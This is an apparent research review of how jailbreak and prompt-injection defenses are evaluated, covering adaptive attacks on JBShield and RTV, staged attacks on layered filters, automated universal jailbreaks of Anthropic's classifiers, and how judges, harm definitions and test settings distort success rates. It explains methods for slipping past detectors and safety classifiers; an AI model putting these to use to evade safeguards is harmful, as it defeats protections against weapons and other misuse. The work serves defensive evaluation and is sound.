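They also left out defenses in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They name three of these defenses and note that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks. That is a fair reason to treat them separately, but if the three had been included, the same attacks would have beaten roughly twelve of fifteen defenses instead of twelve of twelve.

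Even with a random sample, twelve failures out of twelve would be consistent with a true failure rate as low as 74%. Only one of the twelve methods is an inference-time jailbreak defense. As the paper warns, the success rates can't be averaged or ranked across all twelve, because the benchmarks and attacks differed.

The individual defenses can still fail. One working attack is enough to show this for RPO, however the researchers chose the attack.

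### JBShield: from 0% to 46%

JBShield's designers tested the activation-based defense against attacks they had adapted to it, and reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), the original paper doesn't describe those attacks in detail, and no public code for them existed when the two researchers tried to repeat the test.

JBShield's detector compares a prompt's activations with two directions, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaks, and flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. The full system then steers the model towards recognising the harm instead of returning a stock refusal.

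The new attackers had complete access to the model and the defense, including the thresholds, and could use up to 600 optimisation steps per request. In their early attempts, an attack aimed only at the model's refusals got past the detector with a harmful answer 1% to 6% of the time. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that JBShield withstands an attacker with full access. Attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 50% of the time, and an attack aimed at both averaged 46.2% over five settings, with a maximum of 53.4%.

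The same attack succeeded against the full system 24% to 31% of the time, so steering stopped a good part of what the detector missed. When Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples and attacked each version afresh, the success rate against the full system ranged from 26% to 38%.

These rates count only the requests for which the attack produced a candidate prompt, which was 88 of 100 in the strongest of the five settings. Counting all 100 requests lowers the rate in that setting from 53.4% to 47%, and from 30.7% to 27% against the full system, but both are still far above 0%.

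Much of the failure comes from the detector's rule, which blocks a prompt only if it scores above the thresholds for both jailbreaks and harmful content. Every candidate prompt from the combined attack still scored above the jailbreak threshold, but almost none scored above the one for harmful content. Blocking on either score would have caught all of these prompts. It would probably also have caused more false alarms, and the attacker would then have adapted to the new rule.

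Derya and Sunar propose a replacement, RTV, which examines activations at three layers and five token positions. It blocks prompts whose activation pattern matches neither harmless prompts nor plainly harmful ones, which the model can refuse by itself. Their strongest attack on RTV succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and needed on average 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield.

This is a much better result than JBShield's, but it comes from the designers' attack on their own defense, as did JBShield's 0%. Seven in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. Most attempts ran close to the 600-step limit, but the successful ones finished much earlier, so a higher limit might not produce many more successes.

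A bigger concern is that attackers don't need to attack RTV this way. RTV detected only 58% of prompts from PAIR, the older prose-rewriting attack, which doesn't use any knowledge of the defense, while JBShield detected 77%. Not every undetected prompt will get a harmful answer, but a sensible attacker would start with PAIR, so 7% is a poor estimate of the worst case. All of these tests used a single target model.

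### Do layers help?

Defense in depth is the practice of placing several safeguards in a row. The usual argument for it is that if two filters each stop 90% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks should get through both.

An adaptive attacker can undo much of the benefit of layered defenses by working on one layer at a time. Suppose each of two layers takes about 1,000 random tries to get past. If the system reveals which layer refused, the attacker can defeat them in turn, in about 2,000 tries total. If the attacker has to get past both at once and learns nothing from a partial success, it takes about a million tries.

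McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, mostly from the non-profit FAR.AI, tested this in *STACK* (2026) on a pipeline of open models, with Qwen3-14B between an input filter and an output filter. Their best filters used Gemma 2, a general-purpose model, with instructions and a few examples. These did better than ShieldGemma, which Google had fine-tuned from the same base model. On ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent use, three existing attacks each had a 0% success rate.

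An attack designed for layered systems then reached 71%. It took 507 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors, was told which layer had blocked each query, and had 40 tries at each request. The team let the filters refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most companies would tolerate, which made the attack harder. In other ways the test favored the attack. The 71% is the best result of four versions, and the team seems to have tuned the attack on the same requests it used for the final score.

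The researchers also developed an attack on a stand-in pipeline and then used it on the real one. This attack reached 33% and took only 15 hours of computing. In principle, it sends the target just 40 queries per request, which monitoring would be less likely to notice. But the researchers saved time by first testing candidates on the target's individual filters, so an attacker without that access wouldn't get exactly the same result.

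Layers did help in this experiment. They stopped every existing attack on ClearHarm, and even the best staged attack did worse than an ordinary attack on the unfiltered model. How much they help seems to depend on what the system reveals about them. McKenzie and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a query, and that attackers could infer this for GPT-5. They recommend making all refusals look alike and keeping the filters, and any closely related ones, private.

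It also matters whether the layers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a text classifier overlapped less than those of two text classifiers, and that the mixed pair let fewer attacks through. They measured this on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teaming, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain if an attacker targeted that pair. Many probes also miss unfamiliar prompts even when nobody is trying to fool them.

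### Anthropic's classifiers under attack

Few filters have had as much adversarial testing as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. The developers write rules for which kinds of content to permit and forbid, and language models generate examples from those rules. The examples are used to train one classifier that screens prompts and another that screens answers.

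Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype defense meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had gotten the model to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, but participants had extracted some harmful information.

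The paper's abstract also reports that refusals on real traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. That figure is for a later version. The prototype that withstood the 3,000 hours of human testing refused far more harmless requests. The paper reports no such human test of the later version, whose main robustness result comes from an automated test in which it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers.

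*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a later seven-day challenge in which participants broke a version of the system. They spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, and one had a fully universal jailbreak.

The 2026 successor did better against human red-teamers. They made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that answers more than five of the eight questions in sufficient detail. At the old design's rate, they would have found about four. The improvement is plausible but not certain. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this good would still occur about 15% of the time.

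Davies and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, then attacked Anthropic's deployed classifiers with a fully automated method whose only feedback was whether each query had been flagged. After about 660,000 queries, costing $330, the method produced a universal jailbreak for the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers combined it with a simple jailbreak found by people to get past the model's own refusals. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard of its bounty programme. A similar attack on GPT-5's input classifier took 800,000 queries and cost $210.

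The low price leaves out months of research and development. The institute also used accounts exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary account that set off so many flags would probably have lost access. However, 660,000 queries is more than three times what all the red-teamers together sent to the successor, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak was not strong evidence against an attack on this scale.

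The attack probably didn't target the final version of the successor, because it took place in November 2025 and Cunningham and colleagues began running their final system alongside live traffic in December. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested the same method against a deployed classifier of the newer kind, which reads the prompt and answer together. On 25 harmful biology prompts, 92% to 100% of the exchanges got past it, depending on which of three Claude models answered.

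The automated attack in that study also reduced the models' performance by less than 5%, which weakens the common reassurance that a jailbroken model becomes too confused to be useful. The reassurance is partly true for older attacks. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, two attacks of the type that had beaten the original classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other.

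### Is an expensive break still a failure?

Nasr and colleagues judge defenses by the worst case. Following a long tradition in computer security, they assume that the attacker knows the system and has plenty of computing power. They ask only whether a defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors isn't secure, because anyone with a moderate budget can afford that much computing.

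Developers of deployed filters usually have a more limited aim. Sharma and colleagues want to stop people without expertise from using a model to carry out a complex project such as making a chemical weapon. They argue that a novice needs detailed answers to most of the questions that come up, and that the answers must be reliable because a novice can't check them. This is why Anthropic counts universal jailbreaks instead of reporting an attack success rate (ASR). An attack that works on 71% of questions would be much less useful for such a project than that figure suggests. If the project depended on ten answers and each had an independent 71% chance of success, the attacker would get all ten only about 3% of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, though, because questions on one subject will tend to succeed or fail together.

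Davies and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, who would struggle to reproduce the method. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful in practice against unsophisticated attacks. So the two sides disagree more about which attackers matter than about the facts.

Researchers can also test whether a defense makes attacks take much more effort, and some defenses fail that test. In the AgentDojo tests, Prompt Guard raised the median number of queries before a first success from 13 to 21, and PIGuard raised it to 46. A person could type 46 queries in an afternoon. MELON had a far larger effect on human contestants, and the attack on Anthropic's classifiers took months of work.

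How long a hard-to-break defense protects anyone depends on whether attackers can share what they find. If every attacker had to repeat the institute's 660,000 queries, monitoring would be a strong second line of defense. That many ordinary queries would produce about 330 flags at the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for normal traffic, while an attacker's queries would produce 66,000 if the system flagged just a tenth of them. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend looking for patterns across many queries as well as judging each exchange on its own.

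But the finished attack also worked on questions it had not been tuned on. One capable group could develop it and pass it to people with no skill, who would need only a few queries each, so the effort of developing the attack is a poor measure of the effort later attackers would need. The defender would then have to find and block the leaked attack before many people had used it.

The right standard also depends on how severe the harm is. A filter that stops 90% of attempts to write scam emails probably prevents most of the damage. But if the harm is a weapon that could kill thousands of people, one success may be too many, so the worst case is the more sensible standard even for a developer who mainly worries about novices.

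A jailbreak can do more harm on a more capable model, so a filter that was adequate for one model may not be for the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company was pausing releases of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up. He argues that whether people can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test those safeguards.

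## Does the result change with the definition of harm?

Anthropic built its classifiers to block help with a few kinds of weapons. Most designers of defenses aim to block harmful content in general, and what counts as harmful depends on whose list of harms the testers use.

### How the lists differ

Many test sets take their categories from AI companies' published usage policies, which set out what customers may not do with a model. Filters have their own categories. Llama Guard began with six, while its third version follows a list of 13 hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). MLCommons has also written a 53-page standard for judging answers. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) condenses that standard to five pages and also prints the 14 categories used with Llama Guard 4, so readers can compare the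 wording directly.

The lists treat politics differently. Some test sets based on usage policies have a category for political campaigning, so an honest but persuasive leaflet may count as harmful. The only political category in Llama Guard 4's list is false or misleading information about elections. The condensed MLCommons policy forbids voting instructions that don't tell the user to check them with an official source.

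The same medical advice can be harmful under one definition and allowed under another. Suppose a user describes symptoms and asks which medicine to take, and the model names one but adds that the user should see a doctor. Llama Guard 4's list prohibits professional medical advice, so the answer counts as harmful under it. The condensed MLCommons policy prohibits only advice without a clear disclaimer, so it allows the answer. An input filter can't apply the MLCommons rule, because the verdict depends on whether the answer contains a clear disclaimer.

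Matching category names across datasets doesn't make their labels consistent. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merged nine safety datasets under one list of 15 harmful categories. Carrying over the old labels produced mismatches, so the team relabelled everything with three language models and sent the cases where the models disagreed to people.

### The same answers under five scoring rules

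In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much such choices matter. They scored the answers to prompts from five benchmarks, whose categories all come from companies' usage policies, with all five benchmarks' scoring protocols. A protocol includes the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for harm. The answers came from 13 open models: four standard chat models, three with their refusal behaviour removed and six fine-tuned versions, some for medicine or finance. Each model answered each prompt once, so differences between protocols on the same prompts come only from the scoring.

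| Scoring protocol | What counts as harmful | Harm rate, own prompts | Harm rate, ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Almost any answer | 97% | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer | 21% | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 57% | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Clear compliance with a request that breaks the policy | (average score 2.5 out of 5) | 29% |
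| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 20% | 12% |

In the last column, the harm rate for the same set of answers ranges from 12% to 97%. The 97% comes from ForbiddenQuestions and may partly reflect poor judging, because its judge, ChatGLM2-6B, is a small and rather old model. Without that figure, the highest rate is still almost four times the lowest.

For the typical model, the harm rate had a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across scoring protocols and 9.9 points across prompt sets. Khan and Hadfield-Menell seem to have left the ForbiddenQuestions protocol out of this calculation, and including it would have made the first figure larger. But changing the scoring mattered more than changing the prompts for only 8 of the 13 models, and they call the comparison suggestive. Even with the same scoring, changing the prompts can more than double the harm rate, as it did when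 StrongREJECT's protocol was used on ForbiddenQuestions prompts instead of its own.

The models' safety rankings also changed, mainly in the middle. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the models without refusal behaviour were always among the four least safe. But one model fine-tuned for finance ranged across nine of the 13 places, depending on the prompts and scoring.

Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the kind of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models within each category and compared the rankings from different benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.85 for adult content and 0.84 for fraud, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. These figures are imprecise because there were only 13 models. A single correlation of 0.29 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to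 0.7, although averaging over pairs of benchmarks reduces the uncertainty somewhat. The pattern is plausible, since people can more easily agree on what a scam looks like than on what invades someone's privacy. Many of the disputed answers explained how something harmful works without giving instructions, or refused and then discussed the topic anyway.

The study doesn't separate definitions from judges. Some of the spread may come from judges that misapply their own rules.

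### What carries over to defenses

None of the 13 models had an inference-time defense, but the finding about harm rates still applies to defended models because their answers are scored with the same kinds of protocol. An ASR of 5% under JailbreakBench's rule is therefore not equivalent to an ASR of 5% under HarmEval's.

A defense may reduce successful attacks by the same proportion when the definition of harm changes. If a stricter definition halves the number of successes both with and without the defense, a fall from 50% to 5% becomes a fall from 25% to 2.5%, which is still a 90% cut. The proportion can change if the defense stops some kinds of answer more than others. Suppose 100 attacks on an undefended model produce 30 detailed harmful answers and 30 vague ones, and a filter stops 27 of the detailed answers but only 6 of the vague ones. The filter cuts successes by 90% (from 30 to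 3) if only detailed answers count, but by 55% (from 60 to 27) if both kinds count.

Self-reminders and steering methods often work by making the model refuse, but the model may still explain why the topic is dangerous when it refuses. A rule based on ethical concern may count that explanation as harmful, which would make the defense look less effective than it is.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked models, so their unstable rankings don't carry over directly to defenses, which may differ from one another by more or less than models do. Repeating their design with each defense switched on and off would show how much rankings of defenses change.

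### Re-labelling HarmBench under another policy

Suleymanov and colleagues changed the definition of harm while keeping the answers fixed. In their system, CourtGuard, one language-model agent argues that an answer breaks a written policy, another defends the answer, and a third gives the verdict. All three receive the relevant passages of the policy. The team reviewed cases where CourtGuard disagreed with a benchmark's label under the MLCommons and OpenAI policies, and changed the label only if three people all agreed with CourtGuard.

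Relabelling changed 14.7% of the labels in the BeaverTails sample and 14.4% in ToxicChat. The paper gives no rate for HarmBench, but ShieldGemma-9B's accuracy allows an estimate. This filter flagged almost nothing on HarmBench, so its accuracy is close to the share of answers labelled safe. Its accuracy fell from 43% to 36% with the new labels, so a net change of about 7% of the 210 labels was from safe to harmful. The measured attack success rate in that sample would rise by about 7 percentage points, even though the models' answers were the same.

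HarmBench counts an answer as a success if it is an unambiguous example of the specific behaviour the attacker wanted, whereas the MLCommons-style policy counts an answer as harmful if it gives useful help beyond common knowledge, even in a hypothetical or with a disclaimer. One label that changed was for an answer about how fentanyl is made, given to a user who claimed to be a researcher.

Another label change is harder to defend. A user asked how to find workshops that take stolen cars apart, and the model suggested contacting the police, the motor vehicle department and junkyards. Under the new label, this response counts as help with vehicle theft.

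The table shows how the filters' accuracy changed without any change in their verdicts.

| Filter | HarmBench | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84% → 90% | 80% → 89% | 66% → 77% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 78% → 84% | 50% → 63% | 69% → 77% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 43% → 36% | 18% → 33% | 67% → 71% |
| CourtGuard | 85% → 91% | 75% → 89% | 72% → 86% |

CourtGuard gained 14 points on both BeaverTails and ToxicChat, so nearly every changed label turned one of its mistakes into a correct answer. This follows from the team's decision to review labels that CourtGuard disagreed with. The changes also erased WildGuard's five-point lead over CourtGuard on BeaverTails. The new labels may well be better, but they are poor evidence that CourtGuard is a better filter. To show that, the auditors would also have had to review a random sample of cases where CourtGuard agreed with the label.

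Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by keeping the original labels and changing only the policy given to CourtGuard. With the MLCommons policy alone, CourtGuard's answers matched 80.0% of HarmBench's labels. Adding OpenAI's usage policies raised this to 85.2%, a gain of only 11 answers. The gain makes sense because HarmBench's designers drew on the policies of OpenAI and other companies when they chose its behaviours.

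### Filters outside their own list

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters on rules from more than 150 real policies, including social media guidelines, financial guidance and European law. Language models wrote a harmful example for each rule and then a harmless version on the same topic. The next table gives F1 scores for five of the filters. About half of the examples are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would score roughly 67.

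| Filter | Social media messages | EU data protection law | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 66.4 | 86.5 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 38.7 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 25.3 | 51.3 |

ShieldGemma's low result on finance, 1.9, reflects a task mismatch. Suleymanov and colleagues describe ShieldGemma as covering dangerous content, hate, sexual content and harassment, while the finance examples concern things like insider trading and money laundering. The Protect AI detector's zero on plainly worded harmful requests reflects the same kind of mismatch.

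The same applies to company policies. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 and 4 often label records of an AI agent's actions as safe even when the agent has clearly broken a policy. Breaking a policy isn't necessarily harmful under Llama Guard's categories, so the "safe" label can be correct by those categories.

A missing category doesn't explain every low score. Llama Guard 4 scored 6.0 on data protection law even though privacy is on its list. Its definition of privacy may be narrower than the law's, but Llama Guard 2 scored ten times as high on the same examples. Either the newer version is much worse on these examples or something went wrong in the test.

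Results also vary by category, even within a policy that should suit a filter. On categories from Instagram's rules, the 19 filters had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. Meta owns Instagram, and its filters improved on these rules overall, from an average of 0.294 for the first Llama Guard to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4. Most of the biggest gains were in less common categories such as misinformation. On hate speech, an already familiar category, Llama Guard 4 did slightly worse than Llama Guard 3.

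Attacks make a filter's miss rate vary more between types of harm. Kang and colleagues took harmful examples that five leading filters had all caught, and added text designed to mislead the filters. WildGuard then missed 3.6% of the examples about finance and 35.6% of those about data protection law. Testing only on finance would make WildGuard look almost immune to this attack.

### One filter, several average reductions

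When a defense works better on some categories than others, its average depends on how many requests each category contributes. Suppose half of weapons attacks and half of privacy attacks succeed without a filter, and the filter cuts successful weapons attacks by 90% and successful privacy attacks by 20%.

| Test set of 100 requests | Successes without filter | Successes with filter | Reduction |
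|---|---|---|---|
| 80 weapons, 20 privacy | 50 | 12 | 76% |
| 20 weapons, 80 privacy | 50 | 33 | 34% |

Taking the plain average of the two categories gives yet another figure, 55%. All three are correct descriptions of the same filter.

In general, the overall reduction is

R = Σ wₖaₖrₖ / Σ wₖaₖ

where, for each category k, wₖ is its share of the requests, aₖ is its ASR without the defense and rₖ is the reduction in that category. Because aₖ appears in the formula, the target model also affects the weights. Suppose the company switches to a model that answers only 10% of weapons attacks but still answers half of privacy attacks. On the test set with 80 weapons requests, successes now fall from 18 to 8.8, a reduction of 51% instead of 76%. The filter is exactly as good as before in each category, but the category it handles best now accounts for fewer of the successes.

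If a paper reports the undefended ASR and the defense's reduction in ASR for each harm category, readers can weight the categories themselves. A scam-prevention team and a biosecurity team could then draw different conclusions from the same test.

### Can a filter read the policy instead?

Some newer filters take the policy as part of their input, so a company can change the definition of harm without retraining the filter. *SafePyramid* (2026) points out that these filters differ in what they do with the policy and in what they output.

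*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compared several filters on two benchmarks that supply the policy at run time. PolicyGuardBench contains records of agents' actions, and DynaBench contains policies written by users. PolicyGuard and DynaGuard, which are filters that read the policy, were developed alongside PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench respectively.

| Filter | F1, PolicyGuardBench | F1, DynaBench |
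|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (fixed categories) | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B (fixed categories) | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| PolicyGuard | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (general-purpose model) | 81.8 | 76.9 |

Each policy-reading filter does best on its own benchmark. On the other benchmark, PolicyGuard is less than two points ahead of Qwen3Guard, and DynaGuard is level with Llama Guard 3, so training on one set of policies seems to help only a little with another. The policy-reading filters are still more consistent than the fixed filters, each of which scored below 14 on one of the two benchmarks.

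The format of the input may matter as much as the policy. The smallest Qwen3Guard scored 4.3 on PolicyGuardBench. After Pham and colleagues trained it on 1,000 safety cases rewritten as prompts, answers, conversations and agent records, its score rose to 64.8. The training mainly taught the model to recognise the same harm in different formats, so unfamiliarity with agent records, rather than an inability to apply a new policy, probably caused much of the original failure.

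Suleymanov and colleagues tested CourtGuard on a policy much further from the usual harms, giving it Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and 100 edits, half of them vandalism. It classified 90% correctly, as did gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that OpenAI trained to apply written policies. The ordinary version of that model got 86% with the same rules in its instructions, but a difference of four edits could easily be chance. The team didn't test any model without the rules, so the models may have relied on what they had learned about vandalism in training. A harder test of whether a model follows the policy it is given would be a policy that contradicts its default definition of harm, for example by allowing medical advice that it would otherwise flag.

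## How much of a reported reduction comes from the judge and the test set-up?

Two teams that agree on what counts as harmful can still report different attack success rates if their judges differ in accuracy, or if they use different model settings, numbers of tries or attack code. Any of these differences can make a defense look more or less effective than it is.

### The same 596 answers under four judges

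*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels on 596 answers from HarmBench's validation data. Three people labelled each answer, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, trained for this task. The other three were small general-purpose language models instructed to reply "Yes" if an answer gave harmful help and "No" otherwise.

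Precision is the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. The last two columns are calculated from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 1% | 8% |
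| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 1% | 3% |

The attack success rate (ASR) was about 45% by the human labels. The classifier's estimate was somewhat higher, and the two Qwen models missed most of the harmful responses. Gao didn't tune the Qwen models' instructions, so better wording might have raised their recall.

Gao recommends dedicated classifiers over language-model judges, but that advice may only apply to small models like these. Chao and colleagues tested judges for JailbreakBench on 300 labelled answers. The general-purpose Llama-3-70B missed 5.5% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless ones, while the HarmBench classifier missed 12.7% and wrongly flagged 26.8%. Both of the classifier's error rates were much higher than in Gao's test, so a judge's accuracy on one set of answers may not carry over to another.

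### How judge errors distort a reduction

With recall as the hit rate, and the judge's false positive rate (the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) as the false alarm rate, the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues becomes:

measured ASR = recall × true ASR + false positive rate × (1 − true ASR)

If the true ASR is 40% and the judge has no false positives, the measured ASR would be 26% with Phi-3.5-mini's recall and 2.4% with Qwen2.5-3B's. A paper using Qwen2.5-3B as its judge could describe a very vulnerable model as nearly safe.

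Low recall alone doesn't change a relative reduction. If a defense cuts the true ASR from 40% to 4%, both judges would still show a 90% reduction. But on 100 requests, the weaker judge would find about two successes without the defense and none with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

False positives distort the relative reduction. With the HarmBench classifier's error rates from Gao's test, the same fall from 40% to 4% would appear as a fall from 49% to 19%, a cut of 60% instead of 90%. The distortion is smaller for a filter that replaces answers with a stock refusal, since judges rarely flag those refusals. Such a filter also replaces harmless answers that the judge had wrongly flagged, so its relative reduction may be about right, but some of the "successes" it prevented were never harmful.

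These calculations assume that the judge has the same error rates with and without the defense. That may be false for defenses that change how the target model writes.

### Can a change of style look like a reduction in harm?

Gao added a single refusal sentence to the start of answers that each judge had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful text unchanged. This changed between 39% and 88% of the language models' verdicts to "not harmful", but only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. Two people checked 80 answers whose verdicts had changed after this or similar additions. They disagreed on five, but after settling those, they judged all 80 to be harmful. In two of those five, the refusal sentence had misled one of the people too.

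Suppose a defense makes the model open every harmful answer with such a sentence and changes nothing else. The true ASR stays at 40%. The table applies Gao's flip rates and ignores false positives.

| Judge | Verdicts flipped | Measured ASR, without → with defense | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.4% | 39.0% → 38.8% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 25.9% → 15.8% | 39% |
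| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 7.0% → 1.2% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% | 2.4% → 0.3% | 88% |

A useless defense could therefore appear to prevent most attacks. This is an inference, because Gao edited saved answers and did not test any defense. The flip rate for Qwen2.5-3B also comes from only 16 answers. Self-reminders and steering seem most likely to look more effective than they are, since both can lead a model to begin with a refusal or a warning and then comply.

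There is some indirect evidence that style affects judges in real tests. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that answers to PAIR's prompts often contain safety disclaimers or are framed as educational, which led earlier language-model judges to mark harmful answers as harmless. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) compared two popular judges on more than five million answers. The resulting attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models, even though all four models in the second comparison derived from Mistral-7B.

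Judge error can also make a defense look worse than it is. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which a judge made more false positives on models protected by Circuit Breakers, a retraining method, than on unprotected ones.

An output filter can make the measured ASR too low, without changing the style of any answer, if it misses the same harmful answers as the judge. Suppose both detect the same 65% of harmful answers. The filter blocks these and the judge labels the rest harmless, so the measured ASR is zero. If 40% of attacks succeeded without the filter, 14% still do. Chao and colleagues don't allow attacks or defenses submitted to JailbreakBench to use the benchmark's judge, to prevent this kind of overfitting.

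### Repeated tries add real successes and false ones

When an attack counts as successful if any one of several answers is judged harmful, each extra answer gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attacker who fails 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one recorded success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, looked for such mistakes. They ran five attacks on four models, including one that makes up to 10,000 tries per request. They kept only the answers that a judge from StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. Only 1,437, or 22%, seem to have been harmful. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, judging by its description of the scores.)

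Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of these answers. Judges may do better on an ordinary test, because this sample excludes the obvious refusals that make up most of one, and because one judge had already mistaken every harmless answer in the sample for a harmful one. The sample also can't show how often the StrongREJECT judge misses harm, because nobody labelled the answers that judge had rated harmless.

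Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, separated the real effects of repetition from the false ones more directly. They sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B. With one try per request, none succeeded under any of their three judges. They then collected 100 answers per request at an ordinary randomness setting.

| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 tries |
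|---|---|
| Keyword matching (no stock refusal phrase) | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's criteria | 50% |
| Informal check by hand | about 42% |

Repetition had a large effect even by the manual count, so a single-try test can badly understate the risk. But keyword matching more than doubled the apparent effect, partly because it counted incoherent answers as successes.

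Keyword matching did even worse on an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu. It gave a mean ASR of 96.0% over three models, while the Qwen3 judge gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. With keyword matching, a defense that made the model refuse these prompts could appear to reduce ASR by more than 90 points, although there was almost no harm to prevent.

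Neither judge is always stricter. The fine-tuned classifier found no successes for DeepInception, an attack based on nested fiction, while the Qwen3 judge put the success rate at 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for these answers, so they can't say which judge was more accurate.

The number of tries can also reverse a comparison between attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests beat DeepInception by 64% to 32%. The researchers then gave DeepInception five tries instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from as many as 25 answers to five, and DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. The rewriting attack also had one starting point instead of five, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal. A defense paper needs to give the attacker the same budget with and without the defense, or part of the reported reduction may come from a smaller budget.

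### Settings that change the rate with no defense at all

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, the attack that adds tuned nonsense strings, on Llama-3.1-8B with several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. They varied the chat template (the hidden formatting around each message) and the system message (the developer's general instructions).

| Set-up | GCG's success rate |
|---|---|
| Default template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
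| Meta's recommended template | 77% |
| Meta's template, model weights stored in 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

If a team tested the unprotected model with Meta's template and the defended one without a system message, it could report a 30-point drop that the defense didn't cause. This could happen accidentally if the defense's code replaces the system message with its own text. Mishandling the invisible tokens that stand for spaces can also weaken the attack, and in a separate experiment on Llama-2 it reduced GCG's success rate by 28%.

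Test results also depend on decoding, the way a model picks each next token. Most chatbots choose among several likely tokens, so their answers can vary. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most likely token and normally gives the same answer every time. This makes a test easier to repeat but hides harmful answers that appear only occasionally, such as those Nguyen and colleagues found.

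Test set-ups also differ in how much of each answer they generate or score. JailbreakBench generates 150 tokens by default, while Huang and colleagues score the first 512. A short limit could cut off an answer that begins with a warning before it reaches the harmful part. Beyer and colleagues recommend judging the complete answer, as a real user would see it.

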